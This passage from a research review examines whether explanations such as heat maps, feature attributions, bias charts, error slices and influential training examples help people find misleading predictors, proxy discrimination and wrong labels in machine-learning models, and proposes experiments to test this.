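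Changing an attribute while keeping everything else the same solves this problem, and the researchers used this method to establish the correct answers. But the sceptics' objection applies to it too, because an engineer who has not thought of the tag will not try removing it.

The evidence therefore supports using a model's behaviour to check a suspicion more than to raise one. The baseline display is also hard to separate from a data-centric explanation, since it shows cases sorted by the model's prediction. Its success against concept-based explanations is evidence against one kind of model-centric display, but not against showing people data.

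### Older methods and artificial faults

Defenders of explanations can object that these studies used the methods of their time on faults that researchers had planted. Heat maps of the same generation helped people in another study, so the age of the methods matters less than it might seem. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) again used huskies and wolves, with a model that classified them by background. Participants saw three sets of five pictures with the model's predictions. After each set, they predicted the model's answers for seven new pictures, shown without explanations. Half of the model's answers were wrong, so being able to tell huskies from wolves did not help participants predict them.

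By the last round, people who had seen Grad-CAM heat maps correctly predicted the model's output 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen only predictions. A third group, shown heat maps made without using the model, scored 61.4%, so having something extra to look at does not explain the gain. The LIME study had neither comparison group. Because participants in the Grad-CAM study had to work out the model's rule for themselves, their results are good evidence against the view that explanations only confirm suspicions.

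In the same study, none of six attribution methods helped participants when the model confused kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows which part of an image influenced the model, but not what about that part mattered. Snow and wolves are in different parts of a picture, while the two species of fox differ in details of the same parts. This also fits the difficulty Sixt and colleagues' participants had with highlighted animals. Heat maps seem most likely to alert an unsuspecting user when the misleading predictor is visible, common and separate from the object.

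Medical expertise did not solve the problem in a later trial. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 study of 457 hospital clinicians who diagnosed patients with a model's help. Some models were deliberately biased, for example towards predicting pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and heat maps that highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, did not help them regain it. The trial measured diagnoses, so a clinician might have found a heat map odd and still followed the model's advice.

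Newer tools try to find possible biases without users having to suspect them first. The program in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) generates several hypotheses about an image classifier's biases, runs experiments to test them and revises them based on the results. *SPELUNKA* (2026) looks for unexpected associations in models that connect images with text, without needing labels or a set task. In one collection of faces, it found an association between smiling and the phrase "good person". If such tools work well, users would no longer have to think of possible misleading predictors themselves, but they would still have to judge whether a reported association was a fault.

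There is little evidence that these tools help users who do not know what to look for. In the user study for *DEXTER* (2025), which generates pictures and text to explain image classifiers, 100 crowd workers judged how well the pictures matched what a classifier attended to, which is a different task from finding an unknown fault. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) comes closer to testing that task, because its researchers checked participants' written answers for signs that they had noticed discrimination. Sparse autoencoders, a newer method, also have technical limits. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), they have shown promise when data are scarce or corrupted, particularly for simple spurious features, but often fail on data unlike the training data.

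### An experiment that could settle the matter

A decisive experiment would give blinded users a mix of sound models and models with faults that arose naturally, such as a pneumonia model that had learned to recognise hospitals. Some of the sound models would have been trained on the same flawed data without picking up the flaw, to identify users who mistake a correlation in the data for one the model relies on.

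The researchers would randomly assign participants to see predictions alone, predictions with a tool for changing the input, a model-centric display, a data-centric display, or both displays. Each group should get equal time and a similar amount of material. Many participants should be domain experts. Of the studies reviewed in *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), at least 61.8% used laypeople and only 8.8% used domain experts.

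Participants would then describe in their own words anything the model relied on that it should not have, without a list of attributes to choose from. Judges who did not know which display each participant had seen would score the answers, counting both correct causes and false alarms. The researchers should also record whether participants read the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that its initial assumption that participants would read every explanation in detail was wrong.

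Some participants should receive a specific hint and others only a general warning that models can be wrong. Three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, published in 2026, suggest that such a warning can reduce how much people adopt an AI system's bias. If a general warning worked nearly as well as a specific hint, it would be a simple way to help users who do not know what to look for.

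If half the people shown only predictions named the cause, the experiment would need about 170 people per display to detect a rise to 65% with an explanation, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The sceptics would be right if blinded users named no more causes with explanations than with predictions and a tool for changing the input, and wrong if more users named the cause with any of the explanations, without more of them also reporting faults in sound models.

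## Which explanations expose unfair use of race, sex and their proxies

Someone checking a model for discrimination already knows some of the variables to look for, such as race and sex. This should make unfair use of them easier to find than the use of a hospital tag that nobody has thought of. That advantage is lost when the model uses a proxy, because the explanation shows a postcode or a college but not the group it stands in for.

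### A model that uses race openly

*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) compared four styles of explanation on a model that included race among its predictors. The model was trained on records from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had used to examine COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica reported that COMPAS often overestimated the risk for African Americans.

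The team trained a logistic regression model to predict reoffending from race, age, the seriousness of the charge, and earlier adult and juvenile convictions. They then altered the training data with a program designed to reduce racial bias and trained a second model. The weight on being African American went from 0.177 to −0.036, where 0 means no effect. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 67.1% to 67.6%.

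In September 2018, 160 crowd workers each saw predictions about six defendants from one of the two models, with one style of explanation. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the software had made each prediction fairly. For two of the six defendants, changing only their race would have reversed the first model's prediction.

Dodge and colleagues distinguish local explanation styles from global ones and, in their discussion, "process oriented" styles from "data oriented" ones. The table below classifies the styles by both distinctions. This arrangement is the report's own interpretation.

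| | Model-centric | Data-centric |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Feature weights, drawn as rows of plus and minus signs | Training-data percentages: how many past defendants in each category had the predicted outcome |
| Local | "What if" changes: which change to this defendant would reverse the prediction | Similar cases: how many past defendants with identical features had the predicted outcome |

Participants rated the uncorrected model as less fair than the corrected one, and predictions that depended on race as less fair than those that did not. The gap between race-dependent predictions and the others was wider with local explanations than with global ones, and widest with "what if" explanations of the uncorrected model.

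The tests support these findings to different degrees. A larger F means a larger difference relative to random variation. In the paper, a marginal result is one with p between 0.05 and 0.10.

| Question | F | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did ratings differ between race-dependent and other cases? | F(1,152) = 103.25 | < 0.001 | Significant |
| Did ratings differ between the two models? | F(1,152) = 4.65 | 0.03 | Significant |
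| Did the gap between cases depend on the style? | F(3,152) = 2.35 | 0.07 | Marginal |
| "What if" changes against feature weights | F(1,156) = 5.14 | 0.02 | Significant |
| "What if" changes against training-data percentages | F(1,156) = 3.29 | 0.07 | Marginal |
| Similar cases against feature weights | F(1,156) = 3.36 | 0.07 | Marginal |
| Did the style's effect on the gap depend on the model? | F(3,152) = 0.54 | 0.66 | Not significant |
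| The same question, allowing for participants' prior views | F(3,144) = 2.96 | 0.03 | Significant |

The advantage of local over global styles therefore rests on one significant comparison and two marginal ones. The paper reports no difference between "what if" changes and similar cases, so it doesn't show that model-centric explanations expose racial bias better than data-centric ones.

"What if" changes seemed to work only for people who already thought that using race was unfair. About a third of the participants (33.1%) considered it fair or were neutral, and they did not rate the uncorrected model as less fair than the corrected one. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the paper implies. The paper reports the relevant interaction as significant (F(3,144) = 2.59, p = 0.05), but that F corresponds to a p-value of about 0.055, which is marginal by the paper's own rule. The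 eight experimental groups had about 20 people each, of whom only six or seven did not consider the use of race unfair.

"What if" changes also had a built-in advantage. The researchers identified unfair cases by checking whether changing the defendant's race reversed the prediction, and the "what if" display showed the result of that check. In one explanation, participants read that the software would have made the opposite prediction if Nolan had been "Caucasian", so they didn't have to infer the effect of race themselves.

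People shown similar cases may have rated the race-dependent predictions as unfair because the evidence looked thin, without noticing that race affected them. Every one of these predictions was a close call, with the first model's confidence averaging 52%, so the past defendants with identical features were often split almost evenly between those who reoffended and those who didn't. One participant objected that "only a little over 50% reoffended".

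Only a few participants questioned the training data in their written comments, and almost all of them had seen data-centric explanations, which showed training-data percentages or similar cases. One thought that the share of African Americans who did not reoffend looked too low and that the "data could have been biased". This participant doubted whether the model's reliance on race was warranted, which a feature weight gives users no reason to doubt.

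### A postcode that stands in for a group

Race was an input to the model in that study, so an explanation could list it. Once developers delete race from the data, an explanation can list only proxies for it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose model learns that people in one postcode, which may correlate with racial origin, often default on loans.

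Suppose a model scores loan applicants for risk and adds 0.4 to the score of anyone in a certain postcode. Eighty of 100 applicants from group A live there, compared with 20 of 100 from group B. The groups are otherwise alike. The postcode adds 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to group A's average score and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 to group B's, a difference of 0.24.

Feature attribution gives group membership a score of zero, because changing it while keeping the postcode fixed never changes the output. The postcode gets a score of +0.2, relative to the average applicant, for everyone who lives there. Two residents from different groups therefore receive the same explanation. A "what if" display, which worked best when race was an input, would show that belonging to the other group would have made no difference. This is true of the model and could easily reassure an applicant.

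Some versions of the Shapley value fill in unknown predictors using the correlations between them. If group membership is listed as a predictor, these versions give it a score of 0.06 for a group A resident, even though the model ignores it. The score reflects the correlation between group membership and the predictors the model does use, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the model uses group membership itself.

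A table of postcode by group provides the missing information about how the groups are distributed across postcodes. The last two columns show the effect of the postcode in two different models, which that table cannot show.

| | In the postcode | Elsewhere | Average added by a model that uses the postcode | Average added by a model that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 20 | 0.32 | 0 |
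| Group B | 20 | 80 | 0.08 | 0 |

The difference between the groups is the model's weight on the postcode multiplied by the difference in where the groups live:

gap = 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.24

A model-centric explanation shows how much the model relies on postcode, and a data-centric one shows how much postcode differs between groups. If either is zero, postcode creates no gap between the groups, so a user who sees only one of these explanations can't tell whether there is a problem.

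The table can also mislead if it shows the wrong percentages. Suppose group A makes up only 3% of 10,000 applicants, and 80% of group A and 20% of group B still live in the postcode. The postcode then contains 240 applicants from group A and 1,940 from group B. A chart of who lives there would show 11% from group A, which looks harmless, although the two groups' average scores still differ by 0.24.

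In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), who works at the lending company Upstart, proposes a test that accounts for the size of the group. For each value or range of a predictor, the test divides the odds that an applicant there belongs to the group by the odds among all applicants. This ratio is four in both versions of the postcode example. The test flags the predictor if its highest ratio reaches a limit that the analyst chooses. Using the highest ratio rather than an average helps to catch a predictor that identifies only a small part of a group. However, lenders often don't record race and have to estimate it from names and addresses, which makes the link between the predictor and race look weaker than it is.

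*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) uses a stricter definition. It treats an explanation as a factor of proxy discrimination if the explanation omits the protected attribute but the real people it applies to all have the same value of that attribute. An example is an explanation that doesn't mention sex but holds only for men. "Lives in this postcode" doesn't meet this definition, because 20 people from group B live there too.

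None of these calculations shows whether the gap of 0.24 is justified. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* quotes the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who point out that criteria relevant to a decision can also be reliable proxies. Sharma notes that lenders accept credit scores even though the scores differ between demographic groups.

### Telling users what the proxy stands for

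Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether users notice a proxy for gender. They took real records from Prosper, a small-loan website, and assigned each borrower a gender so that women appeared to repay late more often than men. They also assigned colleges, some of them women's colleges. One kind of model used gender directly and the other used the college. Participants never saw both features.

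The 350 participants judged ten applicants, answered questions about the model, and then judged ten more. In each round, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. Some participants saw a bar chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Participants heard nothing about fairness until after the first round.

Between the rounds, the researchers told participants that the model had favoured men. Some of those who saw colleges also received a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The others got only a general warning about proxies that used postcode and race as its example.

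The table shows how each step changed three outcomes. The first is participants' agreement, on a scale from 1 to 5, that the model was fair across genders. The second is the share of participants who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model. The third is the participants' own approval rate for women divided by their rate for men. An asterisk marks results that met the study's corrected threshold of p < 0.0175.

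| Step | Fairness rating | Cited unfairness | Women's approvals relative to men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations, model uses gender | −0.89* | +33 points* | −0.13* |
| Adding explanations, model uses college | +0.11 | −3 points | −0.10* |
| Disclosing the bias, college model with explanations | −0.43* | +3 points | +0.10* |
| Disclosing the bias and the college–gender link, college model with explanations | −0.66* | +22 points* | +0.16* |
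| Disclosing both, college model without explanations | −0.42* | +16 points* | +0.06 |

Explanations helped people find the direct bias but had no measurable effect on whether they found the indirect bias, and participants' comments suggest why. Some people who saw that the model had marked an applicant down for attending a women's college took this to reflect the college's quality, and one wrote that the applicant "didn't go to a good college". Another suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to find discrimination in the charts.

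The chart of colleges by gender is a data-centric explanation, like the postcode table. Many more participants cited unfairness when they saw the chart, which supports showing both kinds of information. But the chart came with statements that the model was biased and that such a system can discriminate against applicants from women's colleges. Participants who then called the model unfair may have been repeating what they had just read. The final survey for the college groups also asked which feature might have caused the bias, but neither of the paper's two measures of perceived fairness uses the answers.

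Noticing the bias did not reliably lead to fairer decisions. Explanations made participants approve relatively fewer women, even when those participants could see that the model was using gender. Disclosure reversed most or all of this effect. Participants given explanations and both disclosures did not approve significantly more women, relative to men, than participants given no explanations or disclosures (a change of +0.03, p = 0.31).

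An explanation can also make a model look fair by showing only relevant features. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked people to decide whether short biographies described professors or teachers. Two models gave identical recommendations, with errors that followed gender stereotypes. One model's explanations highlighted gendered words, while the other's highlighted words about the job.

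Participants considered the first model less fair, although both models made the same mistakes. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that they were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to override it. The additional overrides were no more likely to correct wrong recommendations, but they narrowed the difference in error rates between women and men. Highlighting job-related words widened that difference. An explanation that omits the protected attribute is therefore poor evidence that a model treats groups equally, although people seem to find it convincing.

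### Showing the unfairness itself

A third option is to calculate the gap between groups and show users which predictors produce it. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, describe a way to do this. One measures the gap, shuffles the values of one predictor among all the cases, and measures the gap again. The predictor's contribution is

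contribution = original gap − average gap after shuffling

In the postcode example, shuffling would leave half of each group in the postcode. Both groups would then gain 0.2 on average and the gap would fall to zero, so the postcode's contribution would be the full 0.24. The user would not have to work out that the postcode was a proxy, but the calculation requires a record of who belongs to each group.

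Their study tested how such a display affected parole decisions. Half of the 48 American participants were Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women, and none was recruited as an expert. They decided whether to grant parole to candidates whose criminal histories came from the COMPAS data. The researchers assigned each history to candidates of both races and both sexes, so that neither race nor sex was linked to reoffending.

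Every participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation from a supposed AI system, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the system's ethnic bias. The order of these three conditions varied. There was no actual model. The recommendations were right half the time by design, and a random-number generator produced the charts, half of which showed high bias and half low. The experiment could therefore test how people react to a bias chart, but not whether a chart of a real model would help them find its faults.

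The team calculated how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates and between men and women, ignoring the direction of the difference so that opposite biases would not cancel out. The first two rows below give the reported averages, in percentage points. The third is a calculation of the difference expected by chance for an unbiased participant who was right 60% of the time, which is about how accurate people were in all three conditions.

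| | Alone (8 decisions) | With recommendations (16) | With recommendations and bias chart (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap by race | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected from luck | 26.7 | 19.2 | 13.7 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, and the falls in the first two rows are statistically significant (p = 0.0002 for race and p = 0.005 for sex). But the expected gap falls in the same way. Someone who makes 8 decisions judges only four candidates of each race, so one more correct answer moves the accuracy for that race by 25 points, compared with about 6 points for someone who makes 32 decisions. The team reports that a simulation run before the experiment found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, but this calculation suggests that those differences could explain the whole improvement. The gap by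 sex shrank as much as the gap by race, even though the charts showed only ethnic bias.

After watching a short introductory video, participants correctly identified the amount of bias shown in the charts 65% of the time and the group it harmed 60% of the time. The paper calls this a high degree of understanding, but participants still often misread a display made specifically to show bias. They also rated the system's usability lower with the chart (65.2 out of 100) than with recommendations only (72.8) or when working alone (75.8).

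### The comparison still missing

None of these experiments showed people a table of how a proxy varies by group without also telling them that the model was biased. Studies that compare examples with feature attributions have mostly measured users' accuracy and their reliance on AI advice, which doesn't show which display would lead a user to a proxy. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people who saw examples predicted incomes correctly 71.1% of the time, compared with 60.6% for people who saw feature-based explanations and 61.1% for people who had no AI help. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), examples made people more likely to follow correct advice than feature-based explanations did, but less likely to keep to their own correct judgments when the advice was wrong.

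Researchers could test this by training two models on the same loan records, one with the postcode and one without it. Separate sets of blinded participants would see predictions alone, feature attributions, a table of postcode by group, or both the attributions and the table. Another set would see the postcode's calculated contribution to the gap. The charts should look alike because design alone can change how much bias people perceive. Every participant should judge the same number of cases.

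If people's judgments follow the arithmetic of the postcode example, participants who see only attributions will miss the link to the group, and those who see only the table will suspect both models equally. Participants who see both displays should be able to identify the postcode as the problem in the first model and recognise that the second doesn't have this problem. They may still fail, because they would have to connect the two displays without a hint, which no participant in the college experiment had to do.

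## Whether influential examples and groups of errors lead users to the right cause

Unlike a table of postcode by group, a display of examples does not label the relevant variable. Someone who looks at twenty misread X-rays, or at the ten training images that most affected a prediction, can take in each image at a glance but must work out what the images have in common and whether that shared feature caused the error.

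Two results give reason to doubt designers' usual assumption that these displays lead users to the right cause. Students who saw only influential film reviews found 3.7% of the planted words, and blinded users shown influence rankings rated a sound dog classifier and a faulty one the same. Both displays ranked single examples, however. Slice discovery aims to sort similar errors into groups, which should do part of the user's work.

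### How slice discovery works

A slice discovery program looks for groups of similar cases on which a model does badly, without anyone naming the groups in advance. For images, it works roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on labelled images that it did not see in training, and record its errors.
2. Turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar numbers.
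3. Cluster the images by their embeddings and by how the model did on them, so that images that look alike and that the model gets wrong tend to fall together.
4. Rank the clusters by how badly the model does, and show the user the most typical images from the worst ones.

The programs Domino and PlaneSpot differ mainly in the second and fourth steps. Domino takes its embeddings from CLIP, a separate network trained to match pictures with text, and returns the clusters where the model's predictions differ most from the true labels. PlaneSpot uses the last hidden layer of the inspected model, along with that model's confidence. It ranks clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. A cluster of 60 images with 30 errors scores 0.5 × 30 = 15, so it ranks above a cluster of 10 images, all misclassified, which scores 10.

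The user then describes the group in words, for example "stop signs in snow". To decide whether such a description is right, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, define a performance gap. If *D* is the set of all images of an object and Φ is the part of *D* that fits the description, then

gap = accuracy on *D* − accuracy on Φ

They count a hypothesis as correct if the gap is larger than 0.2. If a model finds 80% of all stop signs but only 55% of those in snow, the gap is 0.25, so the hypothesis "stop signs in snow" counts as correct.

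### What people concluded from the groups

Johnson and colleagues tested whether slices lead people to correct hypotheses. They trained an image model on everyday photographs and planted no faults in it. For each of five objects (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took the top four slices from each program, 40 in total. As a baseline, they also made 20 groups, four per object, by picking the model's errors at random.

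The 15 participants were computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw 12 groups, without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, they looked at 20 images with the model's errors marked, described where they thought the model did badly, selected the images that fitted their description, and rated how hard the group was to describe. Three participants saw each group, and the study collected 180 hypotheses in total.

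The researchers then tested the hypotheses on a new sample of images. They used CLIP to find images that resembled each description, confirmed by hand which ones fitted it, and measured the model's accuracy on up to 40 of those. They left 44 hypotheses out of the correctness results because they found fewer than 15 fitting images for each.

The last column below shows the share of hypotheses that would be correct if all 44 unchecked ones were wrong. It is calculated from the paper's percentages and standard errors.

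| Images shown | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted the description (of 20) | Correct if unchecked ones were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 | 30% |
| PlaneSpot slices | 49% | 12.8 | 33% |
| Domino slices | 73% | 12.9 | 53% |

Only Domino did significantly better than random errors. The same four researchers had helped to create PlaneSpot, so they had no obvious reason to favour Domino. PlaneSpot's small lead over random errors nearly disappears under the pessimistic assumption, because more of its hypotheses went unchecked (about 19, compared with 9 for random errors).

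Domino may have had an advantage in the check because it groups images with CLIP, and the researchers also used CLIP to find the images for testing each description. They found the same pattern with three versions of the procedure, but all three used CLIP.

The percentages also depend on the baseline. The researchers compared the model's accuracy on each group with its accuracy on the 100 images that CLIP matched best to the object's name, rather than on all images of the object. CLIP tends to pick clear views, so this comparison is fairer when CLIP also picked the group's images. For broccoli, however, the model was right on 88% of those 100 images but only 58% of all broccoli images, so a group with 65% accuracy would count as a weak spot even though the model does better on it than on broccoli in general. Comparing with all images gave fewer correct hypotheses.

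### When a group looks convincing

People found the slices from both programs easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions fitted more of the images. But the number of images a description fitted was almost unrelated to whether it was correct (correlation 0.06). Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of slices. Earlier evaluations had treated this kind of coherence among images as a sign that a slice was useful.

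Slice discovery can lead users to the wrong cause because it looks for errors. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays with a tag and 1,000 without, and a model misreads 100 of each, so the tag makes no difference to its accuracy. A program that searches for similar-looking errors could still fill a slice with 20 of the misread tagged images. Every image in the slice would have a tag, so a user would naturally blame the tag. The slice leaves out the 900 tagged X-rays that the model read correctly, which the user would need to see.

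Several participants wanted this kind of information. One wrote that retrieving other images would have helped show "how good my label (hypothesis) was". Johnson and colleagues suggest tools that let users check a hypothesis immediately, especially tools that search for counterexamples. Most existing tools instead retrieve more images like those that suggested the hypothesis.

People also drew different conclusions from the same images. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices, such as one that everyone described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions differed. More than one of these descriptions may be right, because a model can do badly on several overlapping groups. The disagreement could help a team that discusses and tests all the descriptions, but a single user can't tell from the slice which one to trust.

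Even a correct hypothesis in this study identifies only where the model fails, not why. The model might miss broccoli on pizza because cheese hides it, or because the training photographs rarely showed the two together. Where the errors occur sometimes suggests the cause, as when a hand X-ray model makes most of its errors on younger children without a tag. But slice discovery can find this group only if the held-out data includes X-rays of such children.

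### Wrong labels in digits and X-rays

Influential training examples could in principle show why a model makes a mistake, since they are the cases from which it learned that mistake. Wrong labels are a favourable test of this kind of explanation, because a user can see the fault in a single example. They can also cause bias if the people who labelled the data made more mistakes on one group than on another.

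In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) planted labelling errors in two datasets. They kept only the fours and nines from a collection of handwritten digits and relabelled 20% of the nines as fours. In a collection of chest X-rays, they relabelled 20% of the patients with fluid around the lungs as not having it. They trained a model on each dataset, picked test images that the model got wrong, and ranked the training images by how much each one had increased the error.

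For one misread digit, all ten of the most harmful training images had wrong labels. They were nines labelled "4", an error people can spot without expertise. For one misread X-ray, only three of the ten most harmful images had wrong labels.

For this one X-ray, three wrong labels out of ten is weak evidence that the ranking worked. The researchers argue that three is more than chance, given that 20% of the training images had wrong labels. But they changed 20% of only the *positive* labels, and the two classes were fairly balanced, so the true share was probably nearer 10%. Ten images picked at random would include at least three wrong labels about 7% of the time if the share were 10%, and 32% of the time if it were 20%.

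The aggregate results are more informative. The team averaged each training image's influence over all the misclassified test images and flagged those above a threshold. On the digits, one threshold caught almost 90% of the wrong labels and flagged only 0.40% of the right ones. With about 1,190 wrong labels and 10,600 right ones, about 96% of the flagged images would have wrong labels. On the chest X-rays, images with wrong labels again tended to have higher scores, but their scores overlapped much more with those of correctly labeled images.

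Jørgensen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The X-ray model may not have learned the images well, and the influence scores were cruder because the team calculated the Hessian for only the last layer of the network. Users, whom the study did not test, would face a further difficulty, because only someone trained to read chest X-rays could tell which three labels were wrong. Some of the other harmful scans had odd patterns or artefacts, and a user looking for a common cause could easily blame those.

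A harmful training example can have nothing wrong with it. When the team trained a model on the original digits, the model misread one four as a two. The most harmful training images were valid twos that happened to look like that four, and removing them might fix this prediction.

Developers can also look for wrong labels without starting from one of the model's mistakes. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, ranked the original digits by self-influence, which measures how much giving an example extra weight would reduce the model's error on that same example. A typical digit has low self-influence because many others like it support the same answer. They judged 16 of the 20 highest-scoring digits to be mislabelled or ambiguous. This ranking is useful for choosing which records to check first, but because it finds unusual examples, it may miss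 a misleading predictor shared by thousands of images.

### How accurate influence estimates are

Examples presented as influential will mislead even a user who interprets them correctly if they did not influence the prediction. According to *IMU* (2025), an early study of deep networks by Basu, Pope and Feizi in 2020 found that the accuracy of influence estimates depended on a network's depth, width and regularisation, and that the estimates often failed to predict the effect of retraining.

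Later work explained much of the failure. The influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop before that. It also describes a small adjustment to the finished model, whereas retraining starts from the beginning. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), earlier research showed that the formula more closely approximates how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it to do badly on one training example while keeping it otherwise as similar as possible.

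Removing one example also has a very small effect compared with the randomness of training. Two models trained on identical data differ because they start from different random values and see the examples in a different order. In an experiment in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), predictions of the effect of removing a single example had a correlation close to 0 with the results of retraining. When the researchers averaged over hundreds of training runs, the correlation approached 0.9. The estimates were therefore informative about what training tends to produce, but it may make little sense to ask which single example caused a particular model's prediction.

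Researchers now more often test predictions about many examples at once. Zhu and Cangelosi drew 100 random halves of a training set and added up the influence scores of the examples in each half to predict a model's output after training on that half. They trained a model on each half and compared the predicted ranking of the halves with the ranking by actual output. The correlation ranged from 0.43 for photographs of food to 0.50 for handwritten digits.

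With a newer method, *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) report correlations near 1.0 between the predicted and actual effects of removing 1% of the training data. The older methods they tested often scored below 0.4. *MAGIC* computes a gradient through the whole training run, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), instead of treating the finished model as a minimum. This gradient shows how the output would respond to a slight change in each example's weight. Adding up these responses predicts the effect of removing any set of examples, and calculating the gradient takes about as much computation as training the model.

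So influence estimates are no longer unreliable in general, but *MAGIC* has two limits that matter for finding misleading predictors. It becomes less accurate when more of the training data is removed, for example 20%, and a tag on all the younger children's X-rays could easily affect that much of the data. It is also hard to apply to many predictions at once, which someone searching for an unknown fault would want to do.

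An accurate score also doesn't guarantee that an example shows what a user expects to see. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence*, using language models of up to a few hundred million parameters, trained on as many as 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They removed all the training sentences they could find with a certain property, such as a point of grammar, and trained a second model on the rest. They then took test sentences that the first model got right and the second got wrong, which indicated that the removed sentences had mattered, and checked how many of the ten most influential training sentences had the property.

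Results varied widely. In the largest model, the best method reached 86% for sentences like "there are few cars" but only 30% for reflexive pronouns, as in "the boy hurt himself". A simple keyword search found the reflexives every time. For facts about the world, the best result was 35%.

Most of the other influential sentences for grammar were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". The connection might be harder for a reader to see with facts. In one test, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connected, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Others were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23". The researchers attribute these to dividing scores by the length of the gradients, which can give too much weight to a single mention in a very short text.

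These results also benefited from a hint, because the researchers paired each correct test sentence with a nearly identical wrong one, such as "the boy hurt herself". They then ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct sentence than the wrong one. For reflexives, and for words like "anymore" that need a negative, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough. A user who could write the right pair would already have a good idea of what to look for.

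### What developers want from examples

Interviews and a survey suggest that developers would rather see groups of examples than a single influential one. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) reports interviews with people who worked with machine learning in high-risk fields. Interviewees generally liked the idea of understanding a model through its training data, but developers and end users had different priorities.

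*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* reports interviews with ten practitioners, six of whom were developers, and a survey of 31 people who build models. The survey participants imagined debugging a bird classifier and a credit-scoring model. For each, they saw one mistake and a tool that listed relevant training examples. They could define relevance as the effect of removing an example, changing its label, or counting it ten times as much. They could also choose how to measure that effect and how many examples to see, from one to ten.

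In 64% of cases, participants chose the maximum of ten examples, and nobody chose one or two. To change the examples, 38% chose removal, 39% chose extra weight, and 23% chose a different label. Nobody's full set of choices therefore matched the standard question in influence research, which is how much the error would change without one particular example.

Participants said that a group gave them a better overview and let them check their own idea of what had gone wrong. Those who suspected that the training images were too alike wanted to collect new ones, while those who suspected wrong labels wanted to correct or remove them. Some also wanted the tool to group similar mistakes, since one error might be part of a wider problem.

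This is evidence about preferences, because the study did not check whether people's ideas about the errors were correct, and some participants simply submitted the settings that improved the model most. A larger group gives people more to compare, but people still drew wrong conclusions from the 20-image slices in Johnson and colleagues' study. People may also confirm an existing idea too easily if the group contains no counterexamples.

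### How to test a diagnosis

Johnson and colleagues checked users' descriptions against further images, and Sindlinger and colleagues confirmed causes by retraining. A test of whether examples lead users to correct diagnoses would need both checks. Researchers would start with faults they had traced to particular training examples by retraining the model without those examples. In some cases, the examples should also share a conspicuous feature that did not cause the fault, such as a tag on mislabeled X-rays.

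Blinded participants would see one of five displays:

- the most influential training examples
- the same examples sorted into groups
- random training examples from the same classes
- a slice of the model's errors
- that slice next to similar images that the model got right

They would then write down what they thought had caused the errors, and the researchers would check each answer in two ways. If an answer is right, changing the named feature in new images should change how often the model fails. Removing or correcting the training examples with that feature should also largely repair the fault, while doing the same to an equal number of random examples should not. Both checks would need several training runs, because results can vary by chance from one run to the next.

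Influential examples would count as helpful if people who saw them named causes that passed both checks more often than people who saw random examples, and blamed the harmless feature no more often. Comparing the last two displays would show whether users of slices name the wrong cause mainly because they never see examples the model got right.

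## Whether explanations warn users about a biased model or reassure them

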